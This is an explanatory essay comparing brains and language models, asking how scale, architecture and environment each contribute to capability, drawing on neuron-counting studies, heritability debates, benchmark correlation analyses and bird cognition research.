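# How scale, architecture and environment together produce intelligence and real-world effects

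## What do scale, architecture and environment mean, and why do AI forecasts depend on them?

Scale, architecture and environment all help determine what a brain or an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Scale is the amount of thinking apparatus, and architecture is its design. Environment is everything outside the apparatus that shapes it or that it works with, from a child's upbringing to the text a chatbot learns from.

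AI forecasts depend on scale, architecture and environment because many start from an analogy with brains. The argument is that humans dominate the planet because they have larger brains than chimpanzees, and that much larger AI systems should therefore gain a comparable advantage. But human brains are also wired differently from chimpanzee brains, and human children grow up with language, schools and discoveries made over several thousand years. An AI company can buy size, but if most of the human advantage also required the wiring and the upbringing, size alone may bring much less than the analogy suggests.

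### Brains and language models side by side

The basic unit of a brain is the neuron, a cell that collects signals from other cells and fires a brief electrical pulse when those signals are strong enough. Neurons pass signals to each other across junctions called synapses. Synapses strengthen and weaken with experience, and much of learning consists of these changes. All vertebrates have a pallium, the outer part of the forebrain. In mammals, most of the pallium forms a layered sheet called the cortex. Perception, planning and, in humans, language depend on the cortex.

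The AI systems most at issue are large language models, the programs behind chatbots. They learn to predict the next word in a sequence, as Kearns (2026) describes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. A model makes its prediction with a network of simple arithmetic units, and the adjustable numbers in that network are its parameters. During training, an algorithm compares each prediction with the word that follows and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The texts used in training are the training data, and the total number of arithmetic operations is the training compute. A parameter loosely resembles the strength of a synapse, since both determine how much one unit influences another, though a synapse is far more complicated than a single number.

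| Factor | In brains | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Brain mass or number of neurons. Example: a human brain weighs about three times as much as a chimpanzee's. | Parameters and training compute. Example: a model with 70 billion parameters is ten times the size of one with 7 billion. |
| Architecture | Neuron density, wiring, division into regions. Example: primates have areas of cortex that specialise in vision. | Network design and learning algorithm. Example: the Transformer, the 2017 design behind practically all current language models. |
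| Environment | Upbringing, culture, tools, other individuals. Example: the visual cortex develops poorly without visual input. | Training data and tasks, tools, other agents. Example: the Go program AlphaGo started from records of human games; its successor AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing itself. |

Comparisons between real AI systems seldom change only one factor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that AlphaGo Zero also had a much simpler architecture than the earlier Go program. Comparing the two programs therefore cannot show what effect the change of environment had by itself.

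The word "scaling" similarly mixes scale with environment, because developers who scale up a model usually give it more training data as well as more parameters. Kearns recounts how machine-learning researchers found that a Transformer's predictions improve smoothly when developers increase parameters, training data and compute together, in the right ratios. On the definitions above, parameters and compute are scale, while the data are environment. But compute also depends on the data, since the compute a training run needs grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text.

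### Is intelligence one quantity?

Capability is what a system can do on tasks when it gets the chance, as shown by tests. A working definition of intelligence is good performance across many kinds of task. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) defines it more fully as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. The broader the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence.

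The two philosophers argue that no one can reduce this capacity to a single number without making arbitrary choices. A researcher who tried would have to list the types of task, weight each type, test the system on all of them and combine the results into a score. There is no uniquely correct list or set of weights, and a similarly sensible list could produce a very different score. The usual lists also favour the humans who write them. Humans cannot detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, but nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

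Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy. If they are right, we cannot rule out an AI's broad ability because it makes a bizarre blunder, or infer that ability from a high score on an IQ test.

Scores on AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, follow a simpler pattern than this picture suggests. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the 96 model configurations that had results on all twelve benchmarks in a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and one component accounted for 79.4% of the variance in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives a similar figure, 75%, for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Its scores came from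 the same leaderboard operator, Artificial Analysis, so it is weaker confirmation than a separate set of tests would be.

A single capability score still misses some differences between models. Zhu hid each of four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work and predicted its scores from the remaining eleven. Three factors predicted the hidden scores slightly better than one did with the linear methods that fitted best, but one factor did better with methods based on decision trees. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that a single capability scale predicts benchmark results well, but notes that one model may lead in coding and trail in tasks with images. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) argues that AI evaluation should not be based on intelligence at all, because neither neuroscience nor cognitive science has settled what intelligence is.

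The statistics and the philosophy conflict less than they seem to. The correlations cover a dozen tests that people chose, taken by very similar systems. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider all possible goals and environments, and minds as different as an octopus and a language model. A single index works reasonably well for ranking language models against each other, but much worse for measuring how far a language model is above or below a human, the comparison that forecasts based on brain size depend on.

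### Why size has no share in a single case

Let C stand for capability, and S, A and E for scale, architecture and environment. Then

C = f(S, A, E)

This means only that capability depends on all three. (If capability is really several abilities, each has its own f.) For a single brain or model, the question of what share of C is due to S usually has no answer, as the example of a rectangle shows.

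A rectangle 4 units wide and 3 units high has an area of 4 × 3 = 12. We can't say how much of that area is due to the width and how much to the height, because there is no area without both. CfEY's *Genetic Nurture* (2021), an essay on genes and education, credits the comparison to the neuroscientist Donald Hebb, who used it to argue against asking whether nature or nurture matters more.

We can, however, say how much area one more unit of width adds at a given height. It adds 3 units of area when the height is 3, and 10 when the height is 10. The extra result from one more unit of an input, with the others fixed, is called the marginal return. In a rectangle, the marginal return to width is the height, so the return to one input can depend entirely on how much there is of the other.

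Assigning each cause a share of the result makes sense when the causes work independently and their effects add up. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, by the geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006, first published in 1974), gives the example of two men building a wall. If both men lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid. But if one man prepares the mortar while his partner does the bricklaying, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick would be a senseless way to work out what each contributed.

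Nobody knows the form of f, and three simple candidates lead to very different forecasts. If f were a sum, more scale would add the same amount whatever the architecture and environment. If it were a product, as with the rectangle, more scale would add more to a well-designed system in a rich environment than to a poor design in a bare one. If it were a minimum, the scarcest input, or bottleneck, would set capability, and more scale would add nothing once environment was the bottleneck.

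Dividing growth over time between its causes is no easier. Suppose the rectangle grows from 4 × 3 to 8 × 6, so its area rises from 12 to 48. If the width doubles first, it adds 12 and the height then adds 24. If the height doubles first, these amounts are swapped, so the credit each gets depends on the order. Counting in multiples avoids this problem, since each change doubles the area in either order, but it works only because area is a product. Anyone who divides AI progress between bigger models and better designs therefore has to assume something about f.

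### Why the answer depends on the range of variation

We can also ask about shares by comparing many cases and seeing what the differences between them correlate with. This is a legitimate question, but its answer applies only to the group studied. Macmillan's textbook figure *A geometric analogy to heritability* illustrates this with two groups of rectangles, one where the areas differ because of length and one where they differ because of width.

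If three rectangles are all 3 high, with widths of 2, 4 and 6, their areas are 6, 12 and 18, and width explains all of the variation in area. If three rectangles are all 4 wide, with heights of 1, 3 and 5, their areas are 4, 12 and 20, and width explains none of it. The rectangle that is 4 wide and 3 high belongs to both groups, so the difference in how much width explains comes from the other rectangles it is compared with.

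Geneticists meet the problem when they estimate heritability, the proportion of the variation in a trait that is associated with genetic variation in a particular population. In the simplest model, the trait's variance is the sum of a genetic part and an environmental part, V<sub>P</sub> = V<sub>G</sub> + V<sub>E</sub>, and heritability is V<sub>G</sub>/V<sub>P</sub>. Lewontin warned that a trait may have a heritability of 1.0 and still change completely after a simple change of environment. If everyone in the sample lives under the same conditions, the sample contains no information about how other conditions would affect the trait.

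The simple equation also omits two terms that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* includes. One is interaction, where the effect of an environment differs between genotypes. The other is covariance between genes and environment. For example, plants whose genes make them large may also send their roots into richer soil, which makes the effects of genes and soil hard to separate. Most philosophers of biology conclude that we can infer little about causes from heritability. A minority defends it, and the two sides disagree partly about how large these extra terms are, which experiments can investigate.

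AI models raise the same difficulties. Practically all language models are Transformers, and most learn from much the same Internet text. Kearns reports that their training compute has grown about tenfold every 1.2 years since the Transformer appeared. Because these models differ enormously in size but little in architecture or training data, size will explain much of the difference in their performance, regardless of what effect a radically different design or training environment might have had. The largest models also tend to get newer designs and more data, much as the large plants get the better soil, so a simple comparison will attribute the effects of all three to size.

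The general factor in benchmark scores depends on the sample too. Among the openly available models that Kearns studied, it appears to be largely a stand-in for model size. Zhu reports that the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for size. Zhu's own sample comes from the 2026 frontier, where most developers do not publish parameter counts. In that sample, the leading factor tracked release date. Among the models with known training compute, compute explained little more once Zhu controlled for date. Scale may still matter in this sample, because later models tend to be larger as well as having newer data and better training methods. But estimates of how much is due to scale can differ between two sets of language models only a few years apart.

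### The two forecasting questions

A forecaster first needs to know whether further increases in scale, with architecture and environment held fixed, will keep raising capability at sizes nobody has yet built. Lewontin's paper describes traits that barely respond to genes or environment within the range of conditions a species has usually met, but respond strongly outside it. By the same reasoning, the gains from scale so far, whether small or large, do not guarantee similar gains at larger sizes.

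The other question is whether capability turns into real-world effects, meaning changes outside the test such as output produced, discoveries made or control gained. These effects also depend on things such as money, equipment, permission and time, so a forecast can be right about capability and badly wrong about its effects. Even benchmarks that imitate professional work measure only capability, because they record whether a model can do a sample of the work. Zhu places external economic impact outside the scope of the study.

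Three people framed much of this debate. "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", a 2017 essay by François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, argued against the idea that an AI system could improve itself in a rapid loop and leave humans far behind. Yudkowsky, who had coined the term "seed AI" in 1998 for a system that might start such a loop, answered the essay passage by passage that December. Their exchange did not separate the two questions of what makes a mind capable and how much power a capable mind obtains. In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, took up a narrower part of the first question, whether most training environments would push a large enough model towards general intelligence or only a rare few would.

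## Does a bigger brain make a smarter species?

Among monkeys and apes, species with bigger brains tend to do better on laboratory tests. Across all mammals, brain size is a much poorer guide to intelligence, because a gram of brain holds far more neurons in some species than in others. To measure scale better, researchers first adjusted brain mass for body size and later counted the neurons in the cortex. The neuron count fits the known facts best so far, but few studies have tested it directly against behaviour.

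### Brain mass

If neurons do the brain's computing and larger brains have more neurons, larger brains should be able to compute more. By that reasoning, humans should be able to compute much less than elephants and whales. A human brain weighs about 1.5 kg, an African elephant's between 4 and 5 kg, and a fin whale's about 7 kg.

Brain mass also fails to predict intelligence among animals that are easier to study than elephants and whales, whose abilities people may underrate. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel points out that a cow and a chimpanzee both have brains of about 400 g, while a rhesus monkey and a capybara, a large rodent, both have brains of 70 to 80 g. The animals in each pair can differ strikingly in their abilities and behaviour.

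The cortex's share of the brain does little to explain why some species are smarter than others. By one estimate, the cortex makes up about 75.5% of the human brain, 73% of the chimpanzee's and 74.5% of the horse's.

### Encephalization quotient

Brain mass rises with body mass across mammals, so an elephant may need much of its brain just to run an elephant's body. Harry Jerison, who studied the evolution of brains, proposed a correction for this in 1973, the encephalization quotient (EQ):

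EQ = actual brain mass / brain mass expected for the body

The expected brain mass comes from a curve, a × (body mass)<sup>b</sup>, fitted to data for many mammals. Humans are commonly given an EQ of 7, which means that a typical mammal of our body mass would have a brain of about 210 g (1,460 g / 7). Jerison proposed that any brain tissue beyond what the body needs is free for more complex and flexible behaviour.

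EQ ranks humans first, at 7 to 8. Several dolphin species are next, with values above 4, according to Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*. Further down the ranking, EQ is a poor guide to intelligence. The African elephant has an EQ of 1.3, about the same as a walrus, a camel or a squirrel, which Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, find hard to reconcile with elephants' behavior. Capuchin monkeys have a higher EQ than gorillas, but gorillas do better on cognitive tests.

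Willemet (2013), in *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*, argues that the method could never have worked because it needs one exponent b for all mammals, and each group has its own. When Willemet drew a single line through the data for insectivores (small mammals such as shrews), monkeys and apes, the largest-brained monkeys and apes fell below the line and the smallest-brained insectivores fell above it.

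An animal's EQ therefore depends on which other animals we compare it with, much as the share of area due to width depended on which rectangles we compared. The human brain is about seven times the expected size if we compare it with all mammals, but only about three times if we compare it with other primates.

EQ also assumes that every mammal brain is a larger or smaller copy of one design, which Willemet's data contradict. Monkeys and apes have about twice as much brain as carnivores of the same body weight, and most also have a bigger frontal cortex for a given size of the rest of the neocortex, the main part of the cortex.

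### Counting neurons in a dissolved brain

If neurons do the computing, we could count them instead of weighing the brain. Until 2005, researchers mostly did this with stereology. They cut the brain into thin slices, counted the cells inside small frames placed on some of the slices, and multiplied the density by the volume of the brain region. This is slow for a large brain, and it works only if the frames are a representative sample, because neurons are closer together in some parts of the cortex than in others.

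In 2005 Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a way around the problem, the isotropic fractionator. It destroys the tissue on purpose, so that where each neuron sat no longer matters. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, used it as follows:

1. They preserved the brain in a fixative, cut it into pieces and weighed each piece. The cortex of the right half alone made 148 pieces.
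2. They ground each piece in a glass tube with detergent. This breaks the cells open and leaves their nuclei floating in the liquid. A brain cell normally has one nucleus, so the number of nuclei gives the number of cells.
3. They added a dye that makes DNA glow, measured the volume of the liquid and shook it until the nuclei had spread evenly.
4. They counted the nuclei in four tiny samples under a microscope and scaled the average up to the whole volume.
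5. They treated another sample with an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons. The share of nuclei that carried the antibody gave the share of cells that were neurons.

Suppose each 100-nanolitre sample contains 100 nuclei. That makes one million nuclei per millilitre, or 50 million in 50 millilitres of liquid. If 20% of them carry the antibody, the piece of brain held 10 million neurons.

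The fractionator gives no information about how the neurons were connected, and it can miss some of them because not every type of neuron makes NeuN. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, adds that NeuN levels change as neurons mature. But when other researchers compared the fractionator with carefully sampled stereology on the same kind of tissue, the two gave similar results. Herculano-Houzel's group and its collaborators have now used the method on more than 200 vertebrate species.

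### Why equal brains hold unequal numbers of neurons

The counts showed that brains gain neurons at different rates in different groups as they get larger. Herculano-Houzel reports that a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy in rodents but only 10 or 11 times as heavy in primates. This is because rodent neurons get larger and spread out as brains grow over evolution, while primate neurons stay about the same size on average.

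A neuronal scaling rule is the equation that links brain mass to neuron number within a group of related species. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues give these two, where N is the number of neurons in the cortex and M is the mass of the whole brain in grams:

Primates: N = e<sup>17.125</sup> × M<sup>0.933</sup>

Cetartiodactyls (whales and even-toed hoofed mammals): N = e<sup>17.052</sup> × M<sup>0.600</sup>

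The first terms are nearly equal, at about 27.4 million and 25.4 million, so almost all of the difference comes from the exponents. When brain mass doubles, the number of cortical neurons grows about 1.9-fold in primates (2<sup>0.933</sup>) and 1.5-fold in cetartiodactyls (2<sup>0.600</sup>), and the gap becomes very large over many doublings.

Take a brain of 1,460 g, the human average in the whale paper:

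- As a primate brain, it should have 27.4 million × 896 ≈ 24.5 billion cortical neurons.
- As a cetartiodactyl brain, it should have 25.4 million × 79 ≈ 2.0 billion.

Humans have a measured 16.3 billion cortical neurons. According to the equation, a cetartiodactyl would need a brain of about 48 kg, nearly seven times as heavy as a fin whale's, to hold that many. No such animal exists, so this extrapolates far beyond the equation's data, but it shows how much the exponent matters.

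| Species | Brain mass (g) | Cortical neurons predicted from brain mass (billion) | Cortical neurons counted (billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 | 24.5 | 16.3 |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | 8.2 | 6 to 7 |
| African elephant | 4,420 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 2.9 | 3.2 (12.8 in an earlier count by stereology) |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

The prediction for the elephant uses a third equation, for the group of African mammals that includes elephants. All the figures are from Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues.

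Neuron counts explain the pairs that brain mass could not. By these equations, a 400 g brain has about 7.3 billion cortical neurons in a primate and about 0.9 billion in a relative of the cow. Ranked by cortical neurons, the elephant falls below the chimpanzee, and humans come first by a wide margin.

In the analogy with AI, a neuron count combines scale with architecture, because it is brain mass multiplied by the number of neurons per gram, and the previous section defined neuron density as part of architecture. A milligram of cortical grey matter, the part of the cortex that holds most of its neurons, contains about 21,450 neurons in a human and 3,661 in an elephant. Humans have more cortical neurons than elephants, despite having smaller brains, because their neurons are more densely packed. Their higher neuron count is therefore not evidence that size is what matters.

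### Is the human brain just a large primate brain?

Herculano-Houzel answers yes. In the 2013 chapter, she calls the human brain a scaled-up primate brain. On this view, its cells follow the usual primate pattern, and it stands out for the very large number of neurons that this pattern produces in a brain the size of ours.

The claim holds well for the cortex. According to Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, a primate with our cortical mass should have 16 billion neurons in its cortex. The claim holds less well under the equation above, which uses whole-brain mass and predicts a count 50% too high for humans. The same equation is nearly right for the rhesus monkey and roughly 25% too high for the chimpanzee.

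Humans fit the primate pattern only loosely, but much better than any alternative in the data. The primate equation is off by a factor of 1.5 for the human count, compared with a factor of 8 for the cetartiodactyl equation.

The human count itself is shakier than its fame suggests. Many papers repeat that the human brain has 86 billion neurons in total. Goriely, a mathematician, traced the number to a 2009 study of four men's brains, with a mean of 86.1 billion and a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. With four brains, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is

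86.1 ± 3.182 × 8.1 / √4 ≈ 86 ± 13 billion,

or about 73 to 99 billion. Goriely found only one other study of the whole human brain, which used the same method on five elderly women. It gave an average of 67.3 billion and an interval of about 61 to 73 billion. The highest count among the women was 72 billion and the lowest among the men was 79 billion, so the two sets of brains do not overlap at all.

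Nobody has explained the difference between the two studies. The women were older and had lighter brains, but brain mass showed no clear link to neuron number among them. The laboratories may also have made different systematic errors. From both studies, Goriely concludes that the average neuron count could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion, and warns that researchers have built scaling laws on numbers like these.

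This uncertainty is tolerable for comparisons between species. The figure of 16.3 billion for the human cortex comes from the same four men. If it were too high by the same proportion by which the two studies differ, the true figure would be about 12.7 billion, still around twice the chimpanzee's. The uncertainty matters more for the claim that humans fit the primate pattern, because that claim depends on how close the human count is to the prediction.

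### Why only the cortex?

Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found 257 billion neurons in the brain of one adult male African elephant, about three times the usual human figure. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that coordinates movement and also takes part in some thinking. The cortex had only 5.6 billion, although it weighed more than twice as much as a human cortex.

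Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for every one in the cortex. The elephant has about 45, perhaps because it has to control a trunk or because it communicates with very low sounds. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues see this as evidence that the number of neurons in the cortex, rather than in the whole brain, explains why humans are smarter than elephants.

Counting only cortical neurons is reasonable, since planning and reasoning depend mostly on the cortex. But before the elephant count, Herculano-Houzel had proposed that cognitive ability rises with the combined number of neurons in the cortex and the cerebellum, and by that measure the elephant comes out far ahead of humans. Because the cerebellum was dropped from the hypothesis only after this counterexample, the revised version needs new evidence from other species. The most important test so far came from whales.

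### Two counts of the minke whale

Until recently, whales looked like a clear counterexample even to the idea that species with more cortical neurons are smarter. Eriksen and Pakkenberg (2007) used stereology to estimate that the minke whale's cortex has 12.8 billion neurons, not far short of the human figure. Mortensen and colleagues then used the same method on the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, and found an average of 37.2 billion, about twice as many as humans have. They concluded that the number of cortical neurons does not explain human cognitive superiority.

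The 2025 recount with the isotropic fractionator found 3.2 billion cortical neurons in the minke whale, a quarter of the earlier figure. This is close to the 3.4 billion that the pattern across non-primate mammals predicts for a cortex of that mass. A primate cortex of the same mass should have about 36 billion.

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues suspect that the earlier study sampled too little of the brain. Eriksen and Pakkenberg used 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, so each counted neuron represented about 60 million. The counting frames were probably so small that many contained no neurons. The two studies' counts are much closer for other brain cells, which far outnumber neurons in a whale's cortex and are therefore easier to sample. The older study found 98 billion glia (cells that support neurons), and the new one found 133 billion non-neuronal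 cells, about a third of which line the blood vessels.

However, undersampling may not fully explain the discrepancy. If the frames fall at random, a count of about 200 neurons has an error of around 7% (1/√200) in either direction. Mortensen and colleagues counted about 200 neurons in each of ten pilot whales, and their estimates all fell between 29 and 46 billion, when the fractionator group had predicted about 3 billion. For the minke whale, at least, an unlucky choice of sites would not fully explain the discrepancy either. The older count implies an average of about 11,300 neurons per milligram of grey matter, while the densest piece in the new study had 4,510.

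The new, lower count is still more believable because it fits the counts that the same method has produced for many other species. But the disagreement is not fully explained, and the new count comes from doubling the figure for half the brain of a single adult male. Neuron numbers can vary by 20% to 50% between members of a species, which is far too little to account for a fourfold gap. The team kept the other half of the brain for study under the microscope, so a stereologist could in principle count neurons in the same animal, but nobody has yet done a recount for any pilot whale.

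Herculano-Houzel argued in 2023 that *Tyrannosaurus rex* shared key cognitive features with monkeys and apes, based partly on estimates of its neuron numbers. A group of critics replied that neuron counts could not support this, arguing in part that whales have more cortical neurons than humans but are not smarter. In December 2025, the critics withdrew the whale argument because of the recount but kept their other objections (Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues, 2025, *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*).

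### Do the measures predict behaviour?

The human lead in cortical neurons doesn't prove that this is the right measure, because EQ also puts humans first and fails elsewhere. A good measure has to predict how other species do on tests. The minke whale can't serve as evidence, because its place between monkeys and great apes is based on its neuron count rather than on any test of its behaviour.

Deaner and colleagues (2007) tested how well different brain measures predicted a score of general ability in primates. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* (Bryer, Koopman and colleagues, 2022) describes this kind of score as pooling results from many laboratory tasks, such as finding an object that moved while out of sight, remembering a location over a delay, or switching choices when the rewards swap places. Absolute brain size predicted the score better than EQ did. This is good evidence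 against EQ, but it can't separate the effects of brain mass and neuron number, because the two rise almost in proportion among primates.

*The comparative science of “self-control”* describes a much broader study, in which MacLean and colleagues (2014) gave two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species. In one, an animal repeatedly found food in the same place and then watched an experimenter move it somewhere else. Searching the old place was an error. In the other, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder and then faced a transparent one. Reaching straight for the visible food and hitting the cylinder wall was an error. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success, and social group size was not a strong predictor.

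According to a later paper, *Self-control has a social role in primates* (2025), the original data show a significant link between brain size and success only in monkeys and apes (p < 0.01), with no significant link among other mammals (p = 0.71). The sample included few other mammals, with just one rodent in the hiding-place task, so the analysis could have missed a modest link. Still, the result doesn't support a general rule for mammals.

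The study also included few birds. When researchers added more, absolute brain size no longer looked like the best predictor across distantly related groups, because ravens and crows matched great apes despite having much smaller brains.

Another limitation is that the cylinder test only requires an animal to hold back one unhelpful movement, as *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* acknowledges. Refusing a small reward now for a larger one later is much harder. *The comparative science of "self-control"* praises the size of MacLean's dataset but denies that it tells us how self-control evolved. A link between brain size and holding back a movement would still matter for our purposes, because that ability is useful, but it would be far from a link with general intelligence.

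Unlike these studies, Sol and colleagues (2022) used neuron counts, in a study of birds that invent new ways of feeding in the wild. Species with more neurons innovated more, and measures relative to body size predicted innovation as well as absolute ones did. Caspar and colleagues, who are otherwise sceptical, single this study out because it used real counts and corrected for shared ancestry. The correction matters because closely related species resemble each other in many ways, so ten species of crow are much weaker evidence than ten distantly related bird species. Caspar and colleagues criticise Herculano-Houzel's own comparison of neuron numbers and cognition for lacking this correction.

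Bryer and colleagues studied a different ability, telling a larger quantity from a smaller one. They combined 49 studies of 672 animals from 33 species of birds and mammals, and corrected for ancestry. For each species, they estimated the smallest proportional difference the animals could reliably detect. A value of 0.2, for example, means the animals could tell 10 items from 12. Species with more neurons per unit of cortex were more precise, and neuron density predicted precision better than brain volume did.

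Bryer and colleagues present this as a rare link between neurons and a particular ability. The strong predictor was the *density* of cortical neurons, and their number is not among the effects they report. If the result holds up, it would favour architecture over scale, although it at first seems to support the neuron count.

It might not, since they had measured neuron data for only 12 species. They calculated the number of neurons in other primates from brain mass with a scaling rule, so those numbers add no information beyond brain mass. They couldn't do the same for density, so the density result is based on even fewer species.

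### Body mass and other objections

Caspar and colleagues accept that neuron counts correlate with some abilities across species, but they argue that the link is too weak to infer what an animal can do from its neuron count, because there are few direct tests and the data are noisy. They find the evidence for a special role of neuron number ambiguous even in primates, the most studied group. Relative brain size, despite its faults, also correlates with several abilities, especially in birds.

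They cite Barron and Mourmourakis (2024) among the researchers who doubt that neuron count alone determines how capable an animal is. But they do not accept that paper's data, because they consider the methods used to reconstruct many species' neuron numbers problematic. The cases for and against neuron counts therefore share a weakness, which is that much of the data consists of calculated numbers.

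Caspar and colleagues' most interesting objection is that neuron number is closely related to body mass. In mammals, body mass explains 78% to 82% of the variation in the number of neurons in the telencephalon, the part of the brain that contains the cortex. In primates alone, it explains about 90%, and humans have roughly the number expected for a primate of our body mass. Such a close relationship would be a strange coincidence if neuron number depended only on how much thinking a species needs to do. The researchers infer that larger bodies need more of these neurons, at least partly for sensing and movement.

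Herculano-Houzel, by contrast, has argued that body mass is a poor guide to the number of neurons. Body mass predicts the number well within a group of related species, but it can be badly wrong between groups. A minke whale is about a hundred times as heavy as a person but has only a fifth as many cortical neurons, and a bird has far more neurons than a reptile of the same weight.

The best evidence on how neuron number affects ability comes from comparisons among primates, but in primates body mass, brain mass and neuron number all rise together. Gorillas have more of all three than capuchins, so their better test results don't show which one is responsible. It would help to give the same tests to a set of related species with similar bodies but different neuron counts.

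Comparing species by neuron count also works only if a neuron in one species does about as much as a neuron in another, and Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues give reasons to doubt this for the minke whale they studied. Earlier work found that minke whale neurons have shorter and less branched dendrites, the fibres that receive signals, than giraffe neurons. They also have fewer of the tiny spines where many synapses sit, so each neuron can probably take in less information. All of the whale's cortical neurons contain a protein that helps cells produce heat, compared with about 35% in its hoofed relatives, so they may use much of their energy to keep the brain warm in cold water.

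## Can brains built differently reach the same abilities?

A neuron may do more in one kind of brain than in another, and birds are the best vertebrates for studying this. Some birds rival monkeys and apes on laboratory tests, although their forebrain lacks the six-layered cortex found in mammals and their ancestors separated from ours more than 300 million years ago. Crows and ravens show that an animal can plan and use tools without that cortex. It is much harder to tell whether a bird's brain works as well as a primate's with the same number of neurons.

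### How the two forebrains differ

In most of the mammalian cortex, neurons lie in six layers, and columns of connected neurons run vertically through the layers. Long horizontal fibres link columns in distant areas, which lets the cortex combine an object's colour, shape and sound. Much of a bird's pallium, by contrast, consists of dense clusters of neurons called nuclei. In the first half of the 20th century, neuroanatomists saw nothing like a cortex there and assumed that birds acted largely by reflex, according to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025).

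The difference is smaller than those anatomists thought. In *Why birds are smart*, Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose (2024) report that the bird pallium has layers and columns in its sensory areas, which make up more than half of its volume, but not in the areas that combine information and control movement.

One of these unlayered areas, the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), functions much like the prefrontal cortex, the region behind our forehead that holds information in mind and applies rules. Some NCL neurons stay active while a bird remembers something it has just seen. Others respond to a particular number of items or to an abstract rule. Because birds do this without layers, Güntürkün and colleagues conclude that a layered cortex may be ideal for processing sensory information but is not necessary for complex thought.

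### How many neurons fit into a bird's brain

Parrots and corvids (the family of crows, ravens and jays) have brains of 1 to 25 g, compared with about 400 g for a chimpanzee. But bird brains hold about twice as many neurons per unit volume as primate brains and up to four times as many as rodent brains. They also have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium. A rook's brain weighs the same as that of a marmoset, a small monkey, but has three times as many pallial neurons.

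Birds may be able to support so many neurons because each one uses little energy. A pigeon neuron uses about a third as much energy as a mammalian neuron.

A raven has about 1.2 billion pallial neurons and a kea, a New Zealand parrot, has 1.28 billion. Both numbers are not far below the rhesus monkey's 1.7 billion, though the birds' brains are much smaller. A chimpanzee has 7.4 billion by the count Güntürkün and colleagues use, about six times as many as a raven. If ravens really are as capable as chimpanzees, the total number of pallial neurons can't fully explain these abilities.

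Güntürkün and colleagues suggest that associative neurons, which lie between the sensory and motor areas, matter most. Crows have about twice as many of these as ostriches, whose brains are 2.5 times as large. Crows also have roughly as many as a chimpanzee has in its prefrontal cortex. The researchers admit that this comparison is unfair to the chimpanzee, which also has associative neurons elsewhere in its cortex.

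### Do ravens match apes?

Güntürkün and colleagues describe an experiment in which ravens turned down a small reward and instead took a tool or token, which they used or exchanged for a better reward the next day. The experiment tests only one kind of ability. Pika, Sima and colleagues tried to test a much wider range in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020).

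Researchers adapted a set of tests that others had given to chimpanzees, orangutans and young children. Eight hand-raised ravens took the tests at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months of age, though one stopped cooperating during the second round. Nine tasks concerned the physical world. For example, an experimenter hid food under one of three cups and swapped the cups, or offered an intact strip of cloth with food on it beside a torn one. Six tasks were social, such as finding food by following a person's pointing finger. The ravens usually answered by pecking at their choice.

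The ravens did about as well on the social tasks as on the physical ones. They were best at comparing quantities and worst at keeping track of locations, and they were as good at four months as at sixteen. Pika and colleagues concluded that the birds did about as well as adult apes except in spatial skills.

The ravens compare less well with the apes in the paper's statistics than its title suggests. For tasks where guessing has a known success rate, the fitted model estimates higher success for both ape species in all five groups of tasks. A chimpanzee's odds of choosing correctly (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were about 4.5 times a raven's in the spatial group and 1.3 to 1.7 times a raven's in the other four. These smaller gaps may well be due to chance, but with only eight birds, the lack of a clear difference is weak evidence that ravens and apes are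 equal. The paper also describes the variation in the species gap between groups of tasks as significant at p = 0.059, which is just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

A more serious problem is that the battery may not distinguish very capable animals from moderately capable ones. When other researchers gave it to macaques and baboons, the monkeys did about as well as apes on most tasks. A raven that scores well may therefore be only as capable as a monkey, which has far fewer cortical neurons than a chimpanzee.

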